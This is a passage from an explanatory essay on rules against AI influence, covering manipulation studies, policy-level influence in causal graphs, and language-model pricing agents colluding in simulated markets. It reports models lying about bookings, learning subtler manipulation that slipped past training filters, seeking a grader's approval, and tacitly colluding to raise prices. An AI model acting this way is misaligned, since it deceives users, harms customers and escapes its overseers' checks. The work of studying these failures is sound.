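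It also gives some evidence that written instructions can help. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect users' autonomy lowered its average score for making users dependent by 1.41 points out of 10, and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Telling it to pursue a particular outcome raised those scores by 0.70 and 0.36. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted, so a developer can't assume that the same instruction will restrain two models equally.

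### New kinds of influence

A developer can also teach the rule by example, rewarding acceptable answers and discarding or penalising bad ones. The assistant might then learn to avoid the bad examples without learning to avoid influence in general.

Williams and colleagues saw this in the booking experiment. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The model stopped lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example with the question about the weather. The filter let this through because it looked harmless. The new behaviour was harder to detect than the lie, which users would have discovered sooner or later.

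The team also tried mixing in standard safety examples. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the model still encouraged vulnerable users. The examples did improve its scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer.

*CogManip* may show a similar pattern. In 13,000 conversations, no model flatly denied a user's account of the facts or kept defending an error after the user pointed it out. Vaguer tactics were common, such as blurring the definition of a risk or blaming a real problem on the user's sensitivity. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises blatant tactics but not subtle ones. That is plausible, but the models may also have had few errors to defend in a four-turn conversation with a simulated user.

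When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told to respect autonomy, its scores rose for some subtle tactics, including vagueness and hiding a preference behind apparent neutrality. The researchers think the increase may only reflect cautious phrasing. An assistant that has learned to sound neutral could get the same score whether or not it is steering anyone.

The usual remedy is to add more varied examples. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work on a model that seeks the grader's approval. If the model correctly predicts what the grader wants in each new example, it gets full marks every time, which leaves no low scores for training to correct. The remedy is more likely to work if the model has merely learned too narrow an idea of manipulation.

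It is uncertain how often a learned rule would fail in this way. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one setting often appeared in others, so restraint might spread too. The most direct evidence would come from training a model to obey a rule against influence and then testing it on a kind of influence left out of training, but none of these teams did this.

More specific tests can detect some of what the standard ones miss. In the Reddit experiment, standard sycophancy scores for the Qwen models stayed within about 4 percentage points of the original scores. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found the change by separating at-fault posters from the others and adding a request for honesty. But they knew what to look for, because they had chosen the mix of users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers in the kinds of conversation used in training, where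 targeted behaviour is most likely to appear. Usually only the company that trained the model can do this, because outside auditors don't have those conversations.

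## What if others react to the policy and not to any single act?

Tests of influence usually start from something the agent did, such as sending a message or posting a price. But people and programs also respond to what they expect the agent to do. If they expect a response they would dislike, they may hold back, and the agent never has to respond.

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell the same blender, and each uses a program to set its price. When both charge the high price, each earns 5 a day. B's program chooses its price every morning, and A's program responds at noon. If B cuts its price, it earns 8 if A holds and 3 if A matches the cut. A's program matches every cut, and B's program predicts this, so it never cuts.

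Customers pay the high price because A's program would match any cut by B, yet no act of A's causes B to keep its price high. A's program never makes the matching cut, and whatever it does at noon comes too late to affect B's choice that morning. But if A's owner installed a program that never matched cuts, and B's program learned of the change, B would start cutting its price.

| A's policy | What B expects to earn by cutting | What B does |
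|---|---|---|
| Match every cut | 3 | Holds its price |
| Match 80% of cuts | 4 | Holds its price |
| Match half of cuts | 5.5 | Cuts |
| Never match | 8 | Cuts |

B gains from cutting its price only if it expects A to match fewer than 60% of cuts. An update that lowered A's matching rate from 100% to 80% would have no effect on B, while one that lowered it from 65% to 55% would start a price war.

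B often learns A's policy from an act, such as A advertising a promise to match any price or matching a cut last year. A rule about acts could cover either of these. But B can sometimes predict A's policy from A's interests alone. If A would earn 1 by holding its price after a cut and 3 by matching it, B can work out that A will match. The shop's owner also acted by installing the program, but a rule that binds only the program would not cover that.

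### Adding policies to the graph

An ordinary causal graph of this market has an arrow from B's price to A's price and none in the other direction, so it can't show A's influence on B. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) add a "mechanism" node for each variable, which stands for the rule that sets its value. For a decision, that rule is the agent's policy.

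```
A's policy  ----->  B's policy
    |                   |
    v                   v
A's price   <-----  B's price
```

Intervening on A's price, in the bottom row, changes nothing about B, but intervening on A's policy changes B's policy and, through it, B's price. The but-for test also gives the right answer when the model includes A's policy, because B would have cut its price if A's policy had been to never match.

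Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mouse that can step left or right on ice. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If experimenters intervene on a mechanism by putting the cheese mostly on the left over many trials, the mouse learns to step left. If they move the cheese only once, after the mouse has formed its habit, they are intervening on an ordinary variable, and the mouse still steps right.

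In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm decides whether to hire her. Half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy, but the firm sees only whether a worker has a degree. A worker gains 5 from getting a job and loses 1 from going to university if she is hard-working, or 2 if she is lazy. In one stable arrangement, everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, which gives workers 3.5 on average.

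Now suppose a lottery sends half of workers to university, whatever their temperament. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its policy of rejecting everyone without a degree, and the average falls to 1.75. If the firm knows, a degree no longer tells it anything about a worker's temperament. Hiring a worker of unknown temperament is better for the firm than rejecting one, so it hires everybody, and the average rises to 4.25. The lottery sends the same people to university in both cases, but the firm can adapt its policy only when it knows about the lottery. Hammond and colleagues stress that this knowledge matters more than the order of events.

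Policy-level influence is hard to test on AI systems because a learned policy often stops changing when training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that such a policy is generally not an agent by itself, although the policy and its training process together can be one. Suppose B's program learned in training that rivals match price cuts. If an investigator replaced A's program for a week, B's program might keep its price unchanged because it was no longer learning, and she would wrongly conclude that A's policy had no influence. She would have to retrain B's program or give it time to learn. A language model might adapt sooner because, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out, people can teach it some things in a prompt.

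The graph also depends on who draws it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method in *Discovering Agents* because the method can find an agent in a model with mechanism nodes and none in essentially the same model without them. A company accused of deterring its rivals would have good reason to prefer the graph without policy nodes, so a rule would have to require those nodes.

### Copies that act alike

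Suppose 1,000 shops in different towns use copies of one pricing model, and every copy sets a high price. No copy sees what the others do, so if an engineer forces one to cut its price, the other 999 don't change theirs. But if the developer changes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), all 1,000 prices can change.

```
               Weights
              /       \
             v         v
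Copy 1's price       Copy 2's price
```

The weights are a common cause of the copies' prices, as the sale was in the example shop. The prices therefore correlate perfectly even though no copy influences another, so no copy breaks a rule against causing other agents to act. But the developer controls all the prices, so a rule meant to limit their combined effect on customers has to apply to the developer's choice of weights.

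The rule must also specify how many copies of the model the comparison replaces. Replacing the model in one shop shows how that shop's policy affects its own customers and rivals, while replacing it in all 1,000 shops shows how the developer's choice affects the whole market. Suppliers who ignored a change in one shop might respond to a change in all of them.

Copies that compete in the same market behave in correlated ways, and they also influence each other because they can see one another's prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) simulated markets in which identical language-model agents valued future profits. The agents pushed prices 22% above the competitive level with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it with GPT-5-mini. Shared weights may not be the cause, because *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing different models did not reliably disrupt collusion, and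 that pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly by converging on similar behaviour. A regulator who required rival shops to use different models might therefore achieve little.

### One small push, millions of times

An assistant's policy can also matter because it repeats a tiny influence many times. Suppose an assistant describes a sponsor's blender slightly more warmly than the others, and this raises the share of customers who buy it from 10% to 10.1%. Over ten million conversations, the sponsor gains 10,000 sales. If the wording deters nobody, only about 1% of buyers bought the blender because of it, so no buyer could show that the assistant probably changed her decision.

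An outside auditor would struggle to detect the effect. In a trial with 1,000 customers in each group, the warmer wording would produce about one extra sale, while chance alone typically produces a gap of about ten sales between the groups. With five million customers in each group, it would produce about 5,000 extra sales, and the typical gap from chance would be about 750. Usually only the company that runs the assistant has that many conversations.

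In this case, unlike the price-matching one, every conversation contains an act with a small effect. A rule about acts could cover that act in principle, but would exclude it if the rule set any minimum effect per conversation. The EU's ban has a similar gap, since it requires significant harm to individuals. MacDermott and colleagues note that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it talks only to its developers or to millions of users. They list performative power as one possible measure, meaning how much a company can change the average person's behaviour by changing its algorithm. On that measure, the warmer wording has an effect of only about one in 1,000, so a drafter who cared about the 10,000 sales would also have to count the people affected.

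### Parallel conduct and agreement

Competition lawyers have long dealt with companies that act alike because each foresees what the others would do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement, so similar behaviour by competitors ("parallel conduct") isn't enough to break it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey of learning algorithms in markets, observes that because the law focuses on explicit agreements, some other ways of reaching the same high prices remain legal. B's restraint would normally be lawful, because B decides alone from its own forecast. A court could hardly order B to set its price as if it couldn't predict A's response.

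Two US appeals courts have recently applied this distinction to hotels that used Cendyn's pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the court held that competitors do not break the law merely by each choosing similar pricing tools.

In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a claim that casino hotels in Atlantic City had conspired through their use of the same software. The trial judge had dismissed it because the alleged conspiracy "lacks a rim", meaning that the software was a hub and the hotels were its spokes, but the judge saw nothing that connected the hotels to one another. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the appeal judges relied on the hotels' use of the software over the same period and on allegations that room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell.

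The hotels pointed out that they had adopted the software over 14 years. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that this did not persuade the judges, because a tool that keeps adapting could create an opportunity to collude at any time after adoption. The judges also looked for "plus factors", meaning evidence that points to an agreement rather than coincidence, such as a shared motive after financial trouble. A&O Shearman, another law firm, says the alleged pooling of confidential data is an important variable in such cases. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations.

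The pooled data would also change a causal graph. Hotels that separately run the same software resemble the 1,000 copies, which share a common cause but don't influence one another. But if one hotel's confidential bookings help set another's price, the graph has a path from the first hotel to the second. An auditor of AI agents could look for similar paths, such as shared memory or messages between copies.

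US law can also reach a company that uses its power to keep a monopoly, even if it has no agreement with other companies. In a suit filed in 2023, the FTC, a US competition regulator, alleges that Amazon built an algorithm to deter other online shops from undercutting it. Rivals allegedly learn that cutting prices gains them no market share, so they stop trying to undercut Amazon. The alleged policy closely resembles shop A's, except that rivals learn about it from Amazon's earlier responses.

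The suit also describes a separate algorithm, Project Nessie, which allegedly raised prices where Amazon expected rivals to follow. Fortune (2023) reports the regulator's claim that Amazon switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. Each switch was an intervention on a policy, so an economist could estimate the algorithm's effect by comparing rivals' prices when it was on and off. But if Amazon chose the dates to suit the shopping season, the comparison would mix that effect with the season's. Amazon says that the regulator grossly mischaracterises Nessie and that it used the algorithm to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low.

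### What research on pricing algorithms adds

Shop A's method can work even if its rival doesn't plan ahead. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a company whose algorithm changes prices faster than its rival does and follows a fixed rule over many periods. The company can push prices above the competitive level on its own, even if the rival cares only about immediate profit and so could never sustain collusion. Customers can end up worse off than under full collusion. In simulations, a rival that learned by experience quickly reached the same result. These findings are theoretical, and MacKay told WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026) that the research did not examine which companies use the practice.

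The fixed rule matters because it commits the company to a response. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) treats a seller's choice of algorithm as a commitment that lasts until the seller next updates it. In the paper's model of two sellers, at least one always earns roughly the monopoly profit or more.

Banning policies that punish price cuts may not be enough to keep prices competitive. In the model in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), one seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The algorithm contains no explicit threat, but if the other seller then chooses a strategy that does well against it, prices still rise close to the monopoly level.

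Another option is to check whether each seller's own behaviour is competitive, without considering how its policy affects others. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes a proposal to certify this. It also distinguishes collusion, in which several companies jointly sustain high prices, from one company's failure to compete. A simple version of the check would take the rival's prices as given and test whether the seller could have earned more. In the blender market, B would fail because it keeps its price high and earns 5, when a cut would have earned 8 at A's posted price. But A's policy deters B from cutting its price. So a check like this can detect that a market lacks competition and still fail a seller for being deterred by another.

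The evidence conflicts on whether a plain instruction could stop language models from pricing this way. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that telling agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, pushed prices below the competitive level and close to cost. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that a warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect. The experiments used different models and prompts, so a company would have to test its own agents before relying on an instruction.

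### What a rule about policies would forbid

The best argument for applying the rule to policies is that a rule about acts is easy to escape. The more reliably A's program would punish a price cut, the less often it has to, so its record shows fewer acts that could break the rule. Another reason is that developers choose policies, through training and documents such as Claude's constitution, and can compare two policies in a trial more easily than they can determine how one message affected one customer.

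But a total ban on changing others' behaviour through a policy is as impossible to obey as a total ban on doing so through acts, because A must have some policy and B will respond to any policy it can foresee. B will hold its price if it expects A to always match cuts, and will cut its price if it expects A never to match them.

A rule about policies needs a baseline too, and the choice of baseline can determine whether A's policy breaks the rule. The policy keeps prices high compared with a shop that never matches cuts, but it may change nothing compared with an ordinary shop that responds to each cut in its own interest, because that shop would also rather earn 3 than 1.

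A broad rule would also forbid influence that most people want. A bank's assistant that reports suspected fraud deters fraudsters who never contact it. A company whose program never pays ransoms gives criminals less reason to attack it. If a shopping assistant consistently favours blenders with long guarantees, manufacturers may lengthen their guarantees, though no single recommendation caused the change. Even the expected damages in Garra's experiment worked by deterrence.

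Such a rule would also rule out promises. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) represents a commitment as an intervention on a policy. The paper's example is an abstract game, but its payoffs could describe a supplier's program that ships standard or premium goods and a buyer's program that places a small or large order. The table gives the supplier's payoff first.

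| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goods | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Premium goods | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The supplier earns more by shipping standard goods than premium ones, whatever the buyer orders. The buyer foresees this and places a small order, so they earn 2 and 1. If the supplier binds itself to ship premium goods and the buyer knows it, the buyer places a large order and they earn 3 and 2. A rule against influencing others through a policy would forbid this open commitment, even though it makes both sides better off. The rule would allow a secret commitment, which would not change the order or help anyone.

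Exempting all commitments would allow too much. The supplier could earn even more by committing to ship standard goods at random just under two-thirds of the time. The buyer would still place a large order, and the supplier would earn almost 3.67 on average. The buyer would earn about 0.67, less than the 1 it would earn if the supplier made no commitment.

Checking whether the other side gains would separate these two promises, but it would not settle every case. Fraudsters lose when a bank deters them, and few people would object. Two shops might both gain from a commitment to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. Whoever drafts the rule would have to decide whose losses count before applying the test to a policy.
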